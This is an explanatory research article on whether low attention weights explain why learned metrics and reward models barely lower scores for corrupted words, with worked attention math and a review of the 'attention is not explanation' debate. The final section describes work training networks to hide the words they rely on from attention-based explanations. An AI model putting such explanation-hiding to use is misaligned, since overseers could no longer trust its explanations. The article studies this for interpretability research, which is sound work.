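# Attention weights as an explanation of why learned text metrics miss corrupted words

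## What are attention weights, learned metrics and word-replacement tests?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It is the share given to one token's vector when the network updates the vector at some position in a text (a token is a word or a piece of a word). A learned metric is a score of text quality computed by such a network. Researchers use learned metrics to compare translation systems and grade summaries, and companies train chat models to score higher on them. A known weakness of these metrics is that the score sometimes hardly changes when someone replaces a word in a good text with a wrong one. One proposed reason, the low-attention explanation, is that the wrong word received little attention.

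### Tokens, vectors and the attention formula

Before a transformer processes a text, a separate program splits it into tokens from a fixed list. The Google model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), on which several metrics build, has a list of 30,000 tokens. The list contains common words whole, but the program splits a rare word into several tokens, so replacing one word can change two or three tokens at once.

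The network then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers learned in training. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token and the larger one uses 1,024. The network adds position information to each vector because the attention calculation alone does not account for word order.

Attention is the step at which the vectors mix. The standard version comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, and Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, still give the formula unchanged. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The network compares the query of one position with the keys of all positions. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result.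 In matrix form, with all queries, keys and values stacked into Q, K and V:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the length of a key. For a single position i the same thing reads:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √dₖ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight of token j at position i, and zᵢ is the weighted sum of values. The first of these two lines uses softmax, which raises e to the power of each match score and divides each result by the total, so that the weights at one position add up to 1. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the match scores in a workable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of query and key behave like independent random numbers with variance 1, their product has variance dₖ. With keys of 64 numbers, the typical product is then around 8 in size. Without the division, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token, which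 makes training slow.

This example uses invented numbers to update the vector at "fell" in the text "Prices fell sharply", with one token per word. The query at "fell" is (1, 1, 0, 1), so dₖ is 4 and the divisor is 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | exp | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prices | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 0) |
| fell | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
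| sharply | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and each weight is one exponential divided by that total. The weighted sum of the values is 0.24 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.33, 0.76).

People describe this arithmetic figuratively, saying that the position "fell" attends mostly to itself and barely to "sharply". Even with a match score of zero, "sharply" received a weight of 9 percent, because an exponential is never zero. The weights are shares of a fixed total, so their average falls as the text grows, from 0.33 in a text of three tokens to 0.01 in a text of a hundred. A weight of 0.05 is therefore low in the shorter text but high in the longer one.

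### Heads, layers and reading direction

One calculation of this kind is called an attention head. A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used 8 heads with keys of 64 numbers because they reasoned that a single head would average away distinctions that several heads can preserve. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

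The layer then adds this vector to the one already at the position, a step called the residual connection. The old vector at "fell" therefore carries over into the new one whatever the attention weights are, so even a weight of zero on "fell" at its own position would not remove the word. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection, and the next layer repeats these steps on the result.

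The smaller BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and the larger one has 24 layers of 16, for a total of 384. Each head computes its own weights, so "the attention that a word receives" is many numbers. In a text of ten tokens, the smaller BERT computes 1,440 weights for every token, one per head and position. A single reported figure is either an average of these weights or a selection from them.

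Models also differ in which positions may attend to which. In BERT every position can attend to every other, left and right. The same holds for RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, and for XLM-R, its multilingual relative. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by hiding words: they picked 15 percent of the tokens, put a mask symbol in place of most of them, and had the network predict the originals from the context on both sides. (One in ten of the picked tokens became a random other token, so BERT had to undo some word replacements before anyone built a metric on it.)

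In GPT-2 and almost all current chat models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, because these models generate each token from the ones before it. The network sets the match scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In the example, this would remove "sharply" at the position "fell" and raise the other two weights to 0.27 and 0.73. Vectors early in a text therefore contain no information about how it continues, and only the last position can draw on the whole text.

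### From vectors to a score

The last layer outputs one vector per token, but a metric has to produce one number. Many metrics compute it by comparing a candidate text with a reference, which is a version that a person wrote. Translation metrics may also use the source, which is the original text in the other language.

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) runs the candidate and reference separately through a trained language model (RoBERTa-large for English), which produces a vector for each token. It then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text, measuring similarity by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Averaging these similarities over the reference's tokens gives recall, averaging over the candidate's tokens gives precision, and the combined score, F1, is their harmonic mean. Zhang and colleagues reserve the term "learned metric" for scores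 fitted to human ratings, which BERTScore is not, although its vectors come from a trained model.

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is trained on human ratings. It encodes the source, candidate and reference separately with XLM-R and averages the token vectors of each text into a sentence vector. A small network then learns to predict human judgements from these sentence vectors and their products and differences. COMET also has trained weights, called "layer-wise attention", that mix the layers of XLM-R. These weights are the same for every word and are different from the attention weights described above.

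BLEURT and UniTE put the texts into the network as one sequence, so candidate tokens can attend to reference tokens. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) predicts a human rating from a single BERT vector, the one at a special marker token in front of the sequence. Sellam, Das and Parikh trained the model first on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, some with replaced words, and then on ratings. *UniTE* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) joins the candidate translation with the source, the reference or both, and computes its score from the first output vector. When source and reference were both present, Wan, Liu and colleagues found that attention between source and candidate made the scores worse, so they blocked it with the same minus-infinity mask.

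What attention can explain depends on how a metric computes its score. BLEURT and UniTE compute it from the vector at the first position, which later words can affect only through attention. BERTScore and COMET average over tokens, so each word's own vector also affects the score directly.

Unlike the other metrics, MAUVE (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) scores a collection of texts. It takes a set of machine texts and a set of human texts, and uses GPT-2 to turn each text into one vector, taken at the final token. It then sorts all the vectors into clusters and measures how far the two sets differ in their spread over the clusters. The maximum score is 1, which means no difference.

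A reward model is a learned metric that scores a chat model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chat model further. The reward model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is a language model without its final word-predicting layer. It takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Its training data are pairs of responses, each labeled with the one a person preferred. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually start from the instruction-tuned chat model, so the reward model also processes each word using only that word and the text before it.

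### A word-replacement test and the score drop

Suppose the reference is "Prices dropped steeply" and a translation system produces "Prices fell sharply". A word-replacement test changes one word of the translation, for example to get "Prices rose sharply", and runs the metric again with the same reference. The score drop is the clean text's score minus the corrupted text's score. If the metric gives 0.82 and then 0.79, the drop is 0.03. A drop of zero means the replacement didn't change the score, and a negative drop means the corrupted text scored higher.

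He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a set of stress tests in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. For translation, they used German-English data with two human translations of every sentence. They scored one translation against the other to get a base score for text that should be nearly free of errors. They then damaged the translation being scored, left the source and reference unchanged, and scored it again. A metric fails a test if the damaged texts do not score lower on average than the clean ones. Only the direction of the change counts, so a metric whose scores drop very slightly can still pass. This makes the pass mark too coarse for testing the low-attention explanation, which concerns the size of the drop.

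A fair word-replacement test needs replacements that make the text worse. In one test, He and colleagues replaced ten consecutive tokens with ten random ones from the vocabulary, which produces obvious gibberish. To make training data for BLEURT, Sellam and colleagues hid words and had BERT fill the gaps, which keeps the sentence fluent. But if "fell" is hidden in "Prices fell sharply", BERT may fill the gap with "dropped", and then a metric's score should not change.

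How far the score should drop depends on how serious the error is. Part of COMET's training data follows a rating scheme in which a major error counts five times as much as a minor one, and a critical error ten times as much. Turning "fell" into "rose" reverses the meaning, so it should lower the score far more than a slightly clumsy synonym would.

A drop of 0.03 is also not the same size on every metric. Zhang and colleagues observed that raw BERTScore values occupy only a narrow part of the possible range, and they offer a rescaled version, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.8, a raw drop of 0.03 becomes 0.15, though the metric's behaviour hasn't changed. Reward models have a more natural unit. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, names the Bradley-Terry loss as their usual training objective. This loss treats the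 difference between two scores as the log-odds that a person prefers one text to the other. On that scale, a drop of 0.03 means a predicted probability of just under 51 percent that a person prefers the clean text, while a drop of 2 means 88 percent.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which reflect the process that actually led to the model's output. Suppose the score drop for "rose" is small, and a plot of the attention weights shows little weight on that word. Low attention is a plausible explanation for the small drop, but it may not be faithful.

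They illustrate the gap with an invented system that colours the words of a text by their supposed importance. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights tend to accompany correct answers. The explanation is useful, and plausible whenever the answer is correct, but it is never faithful, because the highlighted words had no part in producing the answer.

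The harm depends on how people use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an account of the model's reasons, and takes that account at face value. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case. The problem extends beyond coloured words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model's written-out reasoning can give a plausible reason unconnected to the computation that produced the answer.

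So nobody can establish that an explanation is faithful just by finding it sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement of faithfulness altogether, arguing that people who could judge it would already understand the model and need no explanation. One alternative is to intervene, for example by erasing the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg hold attention weights to the same standard as any other explanation, even if the weights seem to show directly how the model works. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the dispute over whether attention weights meet that standard.

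Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of a large network will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task and set of inputs. On that view, the low-attention explanation could be right for only some metrics, or for only some replaced words.

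## What does the low-attention explanation claim?

The low-attention explanation comes in two forms. If replacing a word hardly lowers a trained metric's score, the scoring form attributes this to the network giving the new word little attention while computing the score. On this account, changing "Prices fell sharply" to "Prices rose sharply" hardly lowers the score because little from the vector at "rose" reaches the positions that the score depends on.

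The training form of the explanation concerns a metric that is still learning. Developers can easily make training data by replacing some words in good texts and training a network to give the damaged versions lower scores. In *SueNes*, Bao, Luo and colleagues (2020) trained BERT this way to grade summaries without a reference. In one version, they replaced tokens in human-written summaries with tokens from other summaries and trained the network to predict the share of each summary that was still intact, so a summary with 30 percent of its tokens replaced had a target of 0.7. As in BLEURT, the score comes from a marker token's vector, which a replaced word can affect only through attention. If the replaced words receive little attention, the clean and damaged summaries produce nearly the same vector although their targets differ, and the claim is that the network therefore learns little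 from the pair.

Neither form implies the other. Training changes the attention weights, so a metric might give a word little attention at first and become sensitive to it later. The scoring form could also be true of BERTScore, which nobody trained to score corrupted text.

No paper found so far states either form explicitly or tests one directly on a learned metric, though one may well exist. He et al. come closest to the scoring form when they connect MAUVE's missed early errors with GPT-2's attention to nearby tokens, but their claim is more about distance than particular words. *The Inside Story* (2023) reports that explanations computed from COMET's vectors are poor at identifying wrong numbers, wrong names and negation errors, and suggests this may be because COMET encodes each sentence separately and so has no attention between them. This related hypothesis concerns where attention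 is possible and how good the explanations are, so it leaves open how much the score drops.

For the training form, the literature mostly offers competing explanations. Bao and colleagues found word-level corruptions less useful than deleted sentences for teaching a metric to judge content, "probably because of the inertia of the context after words are altered." They did not examine attention. *SESCORE2* (2022), which trains a metric on synthetic mistakes, gives a reason almost opposite to low attention. Random replacement words fit their context so badly that the pretrained model's sentence vectors already separate damaged from clean text, which leaves little to learn.

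Both accounts predict a small gain from training, so observing one doesn't show which account is right. Measuring the distance between clean and corrupted vectors before training would help. If the vectors are already far apart, the task was too easy. If they start close together and stay close during training, low attention is still a possible explanation.

### Which attention weight?

A word has many attention weights, so anyone who claims that it received little attention has to choose which ones to count, and the choice of layer can reverse the answer. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies how a language model responds to routine requests that contain a false claim. When the model complied without correcting the claim, the claim received only about 0.6 times as much attention in early layers as in the comparison cases, but 2 to 2.3 times as much in layers 19 to 27. The paper also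 found equal signs of surprise at the claim in both sets of cases, which suggests that the model had registered the error despite the low early attention.

Averaging attention over all layers and heads avoids having to choose among them, but it can hide a head that matters. Suppose that one of BERT's 144 heads gives a word a weight of 0.9 at some position and the other 143 give it 0.01. The average is 0.016, which looks negligible even if the score depends mainly on that one head. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) uses the average over all layers and heads to measure how attention falls with distance. It excludes the distance of 100 tokens because an attention sink distorted the figure there. An attention sink is a token, often the first in a text, that receives much attention but contributes little to the output. The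 attention plot in He and colleagues' MAUVE analysis also shows an average over layers and heads.

The reading position, meaning the position whose vector the network is updating, also matters. For BLEURT the natural choice in the last layer is the marker token, while for COMET every position counts. *Beyond Scores* (2026) measures how much the outputs of different layers contribute to the effect of a changed word on the rating in two language models that grade summaries, Themis and Prometheus, each with 32 layers of 32 heads. When a preposition is changed, the attention effects spread to the two or three tokens that follow it. When a name or number is changed, they stay at the changed word's own position in the middle layers, where the paper interprets the network as retrieving information from elsewhere in the article. For names and numbers, the relevant quantity is the attention that the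 changed word's position gives to other words, which can't be inferred from a low figure for the attention it receives.

It also matters whether the weights are measured on the clean text or the corrupted one, since they differ. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) gives an example in which "metric" attends to "amazing" with a weight of 0.07. Replacing the nearby word "is" with a symbol for an unknown word raises that weight to 0.08, and deleting "is" raises it to 0.12, although neither "metric" nor "amazing" has changed.

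The shift can be much larger at the corrupted words themselves. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typing errors into questions for language models and measured the share of all attention that fell on the misspelled words. When 30 percent of words were misspelled by swapping adjacent letters, the share reached 0.53 in Qwen3.5-9B but 0.17 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect depends heavily on the model. Misspelled words draw more attention partly because each breaks into several unusual tokens, and each token has its own weight. A fluent replacement such as "rose" for "fell" may not have this effect, but measuring attention only on the clean text would not show whether it does.

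Researchers who use the low-attention explanation need to specify which attention weight they mean before they see the scores. Otherwise, after seeing a small score drop, they can almost always find some layer or head in which the replaced word's weight was low. For BLEURT, they might choose the marker token's attention weight on the word to be replaced, computed on the clean text in the last layer and averaged over heads.

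### What one head does when one word changes

The difference between the clean and the corrupted text matters more than it may seem. Consider a single head at a single reading position. Someone replaces one word elsewhere in the text, and the query at the reading position and all the other tokens stay fixed. Let a be the replaced word's old attention weight and v its old value. The other tokens share the remaining weight, 1 − a. Let m be the weighted mean of their values. The head's output is then

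z = a v + (1 − a) m = m + a(v − m)

The new word has a weight a′ and a value v′. The other tokens keep their keys, and the query is the same, so their match scores do not change. If the new word takes a larger share, all the other weights shrink by the same factor, and their weighted mean is still m. So the new output is

z′ = m + a′(v′ − m)

and the change is

z′ − z = a′(v′ − m) − a(v − m)

The old weight a appears only in the last term, the old word's contribution, so that term is small when a is small. But the other term is the new word's contribution, and a does not limit it, because the new word has its own key, which may match the query far better than the old one did.

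In an invented example, three tokens have match scores (also called logits) of 2, 1 and −2 after the division by √dₖ, and their values are the single numbers 1, 0.5 and 0. The attention weights are 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, and the output is 0.854. The third token gets very little attention. The table shows how much deleting or replacing it changes the output.

| Third word | Match score | Value | Attention weight | Output | Change |
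|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.854 | |
| Deleted | | | | 0.866 | +0.01 |
| Replacement with the same match score | −2 | −3 | 0.013 | 0.814 | −0.04 |
| Replacement with a higher match score | 2 | −3 | 0.422 | −0.767 | −1.62 |

Both replacements have the value −3 and take the place of the same low-attention word. One changes the output about forty times as much as the other, only because it receives more attention.

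Rearranging the formula shows when the low-attention explanation would be right:

z′ − z = a(v′ − v) + (a′ − a)(v′ − m)

The first term is the effect of the new content at the old weight, and the second is the effect of the shift in attention. For the replacement with the higher match score, the two terms are −0.04 and −1.58. If the shift in attention is negligible, only a(v′ − v) remains, and a small a keeps the change small unless the values are very far apart. The shift could often be negligible when the new word fits the same slot in the sentence as the old one, since similar words may have similar keys. This is less likely for a random word from the vocabulary. The algebra does not determine how often either case occurs in a real metric.

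Deleting the word, by contrast, moves the output from z to m, a change of −a(v − m), which is small when a is small and the values are of ordinary size. Within one head, then, low attention limits the effect of removing a word but not the effect of putting a wrong word in its place. This difference matters when interpreting experiments on influence, which is how much the output changes when a token is removed, masked or replaced. Madsen and colleagues define a token's influence as the difference in output when a marker for absence takes its place, and they require that the model's training included such markers. That is a sensible way to measure how much the original word contributed. But finding little change after masking a low-attention word does not show that a wrong word there would also have little effect.

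High attention doesn't guarantee a large effect either. In the same example, the first word has a weight of 0.72. If we replace it with a word whose match score is 1 and whose value is 1.25, the weight falls to 0.49, but the higher value offsets this and the output is still 0.854.

The derivation assumes that the query and the other tokens stay fixed. In the first layer, this holds at every position except the replaced word's own, provided the new word has as many tokens as the old one. From the second layer on, the other tokens' vectors already contain information from the new word, so the formula doesn't cover effects that build up across layers. The derivation is best read as a counterexample to the claim that low attention to the original word alone guarantees a small score drop, since low attention doesn't guarantee a small effect even within a single head.

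The training form fares somewhat better in the same head. Training adjusts a network according to how its output would respond to small changes in its parameters. Write a, v and s for the weight, value and match score of the word that now stands in the text, and z for the head's output. The output responds to a small change in the value at the rate a, and to a small change in the match score at the rate

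∂z/∂s = a(v − z)

Both rates contain a, so while a word receives little attention, the training signal that could increase that attention is also weak. In the example, the rate for the match score is −0.05 for the replacement with a weight of 0.013 and −0.94 for the one with a weight of 0.422, nearly nineteen times as large. The relevant weight for the corrupted text is the replacement's, so attention to the original word is again a poor guide. The argument makes slow learning plausible but doesn't show that it happens, because other heads and positions may carry a stronger signal, and the word can also affect the output through the residual connection, which doesn't require attention from neighbouring words.

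### Three predictions of rising strength

"Low attention causes small score drops" can mean anything from a loose statistical pattern to a claim about mechanism. Three predictions distinguish these readings, and each has a counterpart for the training form.

| Prediction | Finished metric | Metric in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Replacing words with more attention causes larger score drops | Corruptions at words with more attention teach the metric more |
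| Correlation with controls | The pattern remains among otherwise similar replacements | The pattern remains among otherwise similar corruptions |
| Intervention | Changing only the attention changes the score drop | Changing only the attention during training changes what the metric learns |

A researcher can easily test the plain correlation by replacing one word at a time in many good texts, recording the chosen attention weight and the score drop each time, and checking whether the two rise together. If they don't, that is evidence against the explanation for that metric and that choice of weight.

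A related result from text classification is mildly discouraging. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tested whether attention picks out words that attack programs had altered in Yelp reviews to fool a RoBERTa classifier. In the most heavily altered reviews, fewer than 40 percent of the altered words ranked among the twenty with the most attention, while rankings based on gradients (how sharply the output responds to small changes in a word's vector) held up well. I would not give this result much weight, because a random ranking declined in a similar way as the number of altered words grew, and a list of twenty has less room for all the altered words when there are many.

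Even a solid correlation would leave the cause open, because words that receive little attention differ from other words in many ways that could shrink the score drop on their own. One such difference is word class. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) found that COMET-based scores moved much less when a number or a name changed than when a random noun did. If numbers also happened to receive little attention, attention would correlate with the score drop even if it played no part in causing it. The study of attention and distance helps with this problem by replacing function words (such as articles and prepositions) with a newline character and, in a matched control, replacing the same number of content words. Sample size also matters, because the average effect of replacing function words varied by up to a factor of two between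 identical runs of that study.

Comparisons of attention also need to account for word frequency and position. When a rare word splits into several tokens, its attention depends on whether the analyst adds or averages their weights. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first of ten tokens can receive attention from ten positions and the last from only one. Any total over positions therefore favours early words, whatever they mean.

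Redundancy is harder to measure. If the rest of the text makes clear that prices fell, a wrong verb may have little effect on the score and may receive little attention, because the information is available elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B. Misspelled words received a smaller share of attention in a set of arithmetic problems than in a set of yes/no questions about a passage, yet accuracy fell several times as much on the arithmetic. They attribute the difference to whether the prompt repeats the lost information; a number in an arithmetic problem usually appears only once.

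How much a score changes when a word is replaced depends on the new word as well as the old one. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) tested automatic essay scorers by replacing words with similar ones, chosen by the distance between their word vectors. It replaced the top and bottom 10 percent of words by importance, as measured by an attribution method (a procedure that gives each input token a number for its importance to the output). Scores differed by only 4.2 percent on average across the models. A small drop may therefore only mean that the two words' vectors were close, so a fair comparison has to hold that closeness fixed.

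The same goes for the amount of damage. *REBEAL* (2026) damages human reference translations and then scores them. Learned metrics reacted less to swapped names when fewer names had changed. With minor noise, the average drop for xCOMET-XXL, a larger successor to COMET, grew from 0.21 to 0.47 as the intensity rose from 0.3 to 0.9. Replacing one word per text avoids the problem if the texts are similar in length.

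After measuring these factors, a researcher can fit a regression that predicts the score drop from the attention weight and the controls, or compare pairs of words in the same text that match on the controls but differ in attention. If attention still predicts the drop, it carries information that the controls don't. But it could be a by-product of some unmeasured property that also determines the drop.

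Only an intervention deals with that possibility. The researcher keeps both texts as they are, changes the attention weights inside the network, and checks whether the score drop changes. In the three-token example, the replacement word with a value of −3 and the original match score moved the output by −0.04. Forcing the third word's weight to 0.3 in both the clean and the corrupted text, and shrinking the other two weights to make room, would move it by 0.3 × (−3 − 0) = −0.9. In that case, the error had little effect because the word received little attention. If the new word's value were −0.1 instead of −3, even a weight of 1 would change the output by only −0.1, because the head has almost the same value for the right word and the wrong one. The problem would then lie in the vectors, and redistributing attention would not fix it.

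Researchers have the tools for such an experiment, though they built them for language models that generate text. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces the attention weights of selected heads with equal weights for all the tokens a position can attend to, while the network processes corrupted input. Zhu and colleagues insert the match scores from a clean prompt into the run on the misspelled prompt, leaving the misspelled tokens' vectors in place. Either method could be applied to a learned metric, with the drop in the metric's score as the outcome. *Beyond Scores* studies models that grade text, but it measures the effect of attention outputs, which combine weights and values, so a large effect could come from either.

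An intervention can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues count an intervention as valid only if training has prepared the model for the altered state, and a head with forced weights may be in a state that training never produced. The score might then fall because the network is malfunctioning. One safeguard is to force the same weight onto an unchanged word in the same two texts. If this increases the score drop just as much, the extra attention to the error did not cause the increase.

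## Can a model give the same output with different attention weights?

Researchers can often move nearly all of a trained network's attention to different words and get almost the same prediction. Since 2019 they have disagreed about whether this disqualifies attention weights as explanations. If a metric's weights can change a great deal without affecting the score, a low weight on a wrong word is poor evidence about why the score barely fell.

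### The 2019 case against attention weights

By the late 2010s, papers commonly printed a heat map of attention weights over a text and treated the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested that practice, mostly on a kind of network that transformers have since replaced. Its main model was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions, so the vector it computes at each word also contains information about the surrounding words. A single attention layer on top computes one weight per word and passes the weighted sum of the vectors to the layer that makes the prediction.

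For comparison, they built a simpler network in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. They trained both networks on ten datasets, including film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries, questions about a passage, and sentence pairs where the network decides whether one sentence follows from the other.

In the first experiment, they compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the leave-one-out effect (the change in the prediction from deleting the word). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ties aside, a τ of 0.40 means that 70 percent of pairs are in the same order and 30 percent are reversed. Where the table has two figures, each is for one of the two classes that the network had to tell apart.

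| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, simple network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (SST) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDb) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
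| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The agreement is weak for the BiLSTM and much better for the simple network. Jain and Wallace suspected that this is because the BiLSTM mixes words, so a weight on the vector at "waste" is a weight on a blend of "waste" and its neighbours. They conceded that a long tail of irrelevant words adds noise to τ. But the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, which was higher by more than 0.2 on average. Attention may still agree with the other measures about the few most important words and disagree only about the rest.

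The second experiment changed only the attention weights and kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed. Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Then they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that put all their weight on different words.

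For many texts, the search found weights that were almost as far from the original ones as the distance measure allows. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01 with both. Shuffling that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. The clearest exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few telltale words determine the prediction and moving attention off them changed it considerably.

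The argument from the second experiment has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
2. For many texts, very different weights produce nearly the same prediction.
3. So for those texts, the attention weights do not faithfully explain the prediction.

### Two objections and four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Their first objection is to premise 1, because an explanation need not be unique. A total of 10 can come from 7 and 3 or from 2 and 8, but 7 and 3 can still be the correct explanation of a particular 10. The average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so 179 attention weights go into a single output number, and it would be surprising if only one combination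 produced it.

The force of this objection depends on what the explanation is for. If a heat map only describes how the network combined its vectors, the existence of other combinations doesn't undermine it. But someone who points to "waste" as the reason for the prediction usually also means that the prediction would have been different without the attention on "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves accept uniqueness as a reasonable requirement if the aim is to understand how a model's inputs lead to its outputs. The low-attention explanation makes this stronger kind of claim, since it implies that the score would have fallen further if the wrong word had received more attention.

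The second objection concerns premise 2. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned jointly with all its others. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. They had acknowledged a similar limitation, that those weights might be unlikely under the network's own attention parameters.

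Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained adversarial BiLSTMs, each with one set of parameters for the whole dataset, to match the original BiLSTM's predictions while making their attention as different from the original's as possible. The table shows the best of these networks whose attention differed from the original's by at least 0.4 on average. It also shows a baseline network that gave every word the same weight. The scores are F1 for the positive class, where 1 is perfect.

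| Dataset | Ordinary attention | Equal weights | Adversarial attention | Distance from ordinary attention (maximum 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |

So a weaker version of premise 2 holds. Whole networks with quite different attention can perform as well as the original, although Wiegreffe and Pinter judged that overwriting weights one text at a time had made this look considerably easier than it is. On the diabetes data, increasing the attention distance to 0.646 lowered the F1 score to 0.690.

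The equal-weights baseline shows that some datasets were poor test cases. On two news datasets, equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01, and Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both, arguing that attention can't explain much in a network that doesn't need it. They also trained eight ordinary networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies without an adversary. It was fairly stable on SST, but for patients without diabetes it varied so much that the large distances in the 2019 search looked less impressive.

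The fourth test, called a diagnostic, used the attention weights from one network as fixed weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out useful words, the simpler network should perform better.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
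| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary BiLSTM's weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned for itself, which is good evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary. The adversarial weights did badly except on the anemia data, where they differed less from the ordinary weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the two sets of weights are not equally good explanations.

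The bottom row can also be interpreted in a way that casts doubt on using low weights as evidence that a word was ignored. The adversarial network behind the IMDb figure of 0.700 itself had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the ordinary network's. It classified reviews this well while putting its weight on positions where the words themselves were of little use. The most likely reason is that the BiLSTM had already copied information from the useful words into the vectors at those positions. If so, the useful words affected the prediction despite their low weights.

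### Networks trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed the same thing more directly, on tasks where they knew in advance which words a network needed. They marked those words and added a penalty to the training objective:

R = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the marked words and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R is zero when the marked words receive no attention and grows without limit as A approaches 1.

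The first task was to classify Wikipedia biographies as being about a man or a woman. The labels came from the pronouns, which were the marked words. The second used biographies of surgeons and physicians, with words that reveal gender marked. The third used film reviews, each with an irrelevant Wikipedia sentence added, and the whole review was marked. The fourth was to predict graduate admissions from reference letters, with the applicant's rank and percentile marked.

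One of the networks was BERT, which made its prediction from the marker token's vector, as BLEURT does. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the marked words and the other words at every layer, so that the marked words could not pass information to them. They then penalised the marker token's attention to the marked words in the head that gave those words the most attention. The attention figures are that head's total for all marked words.

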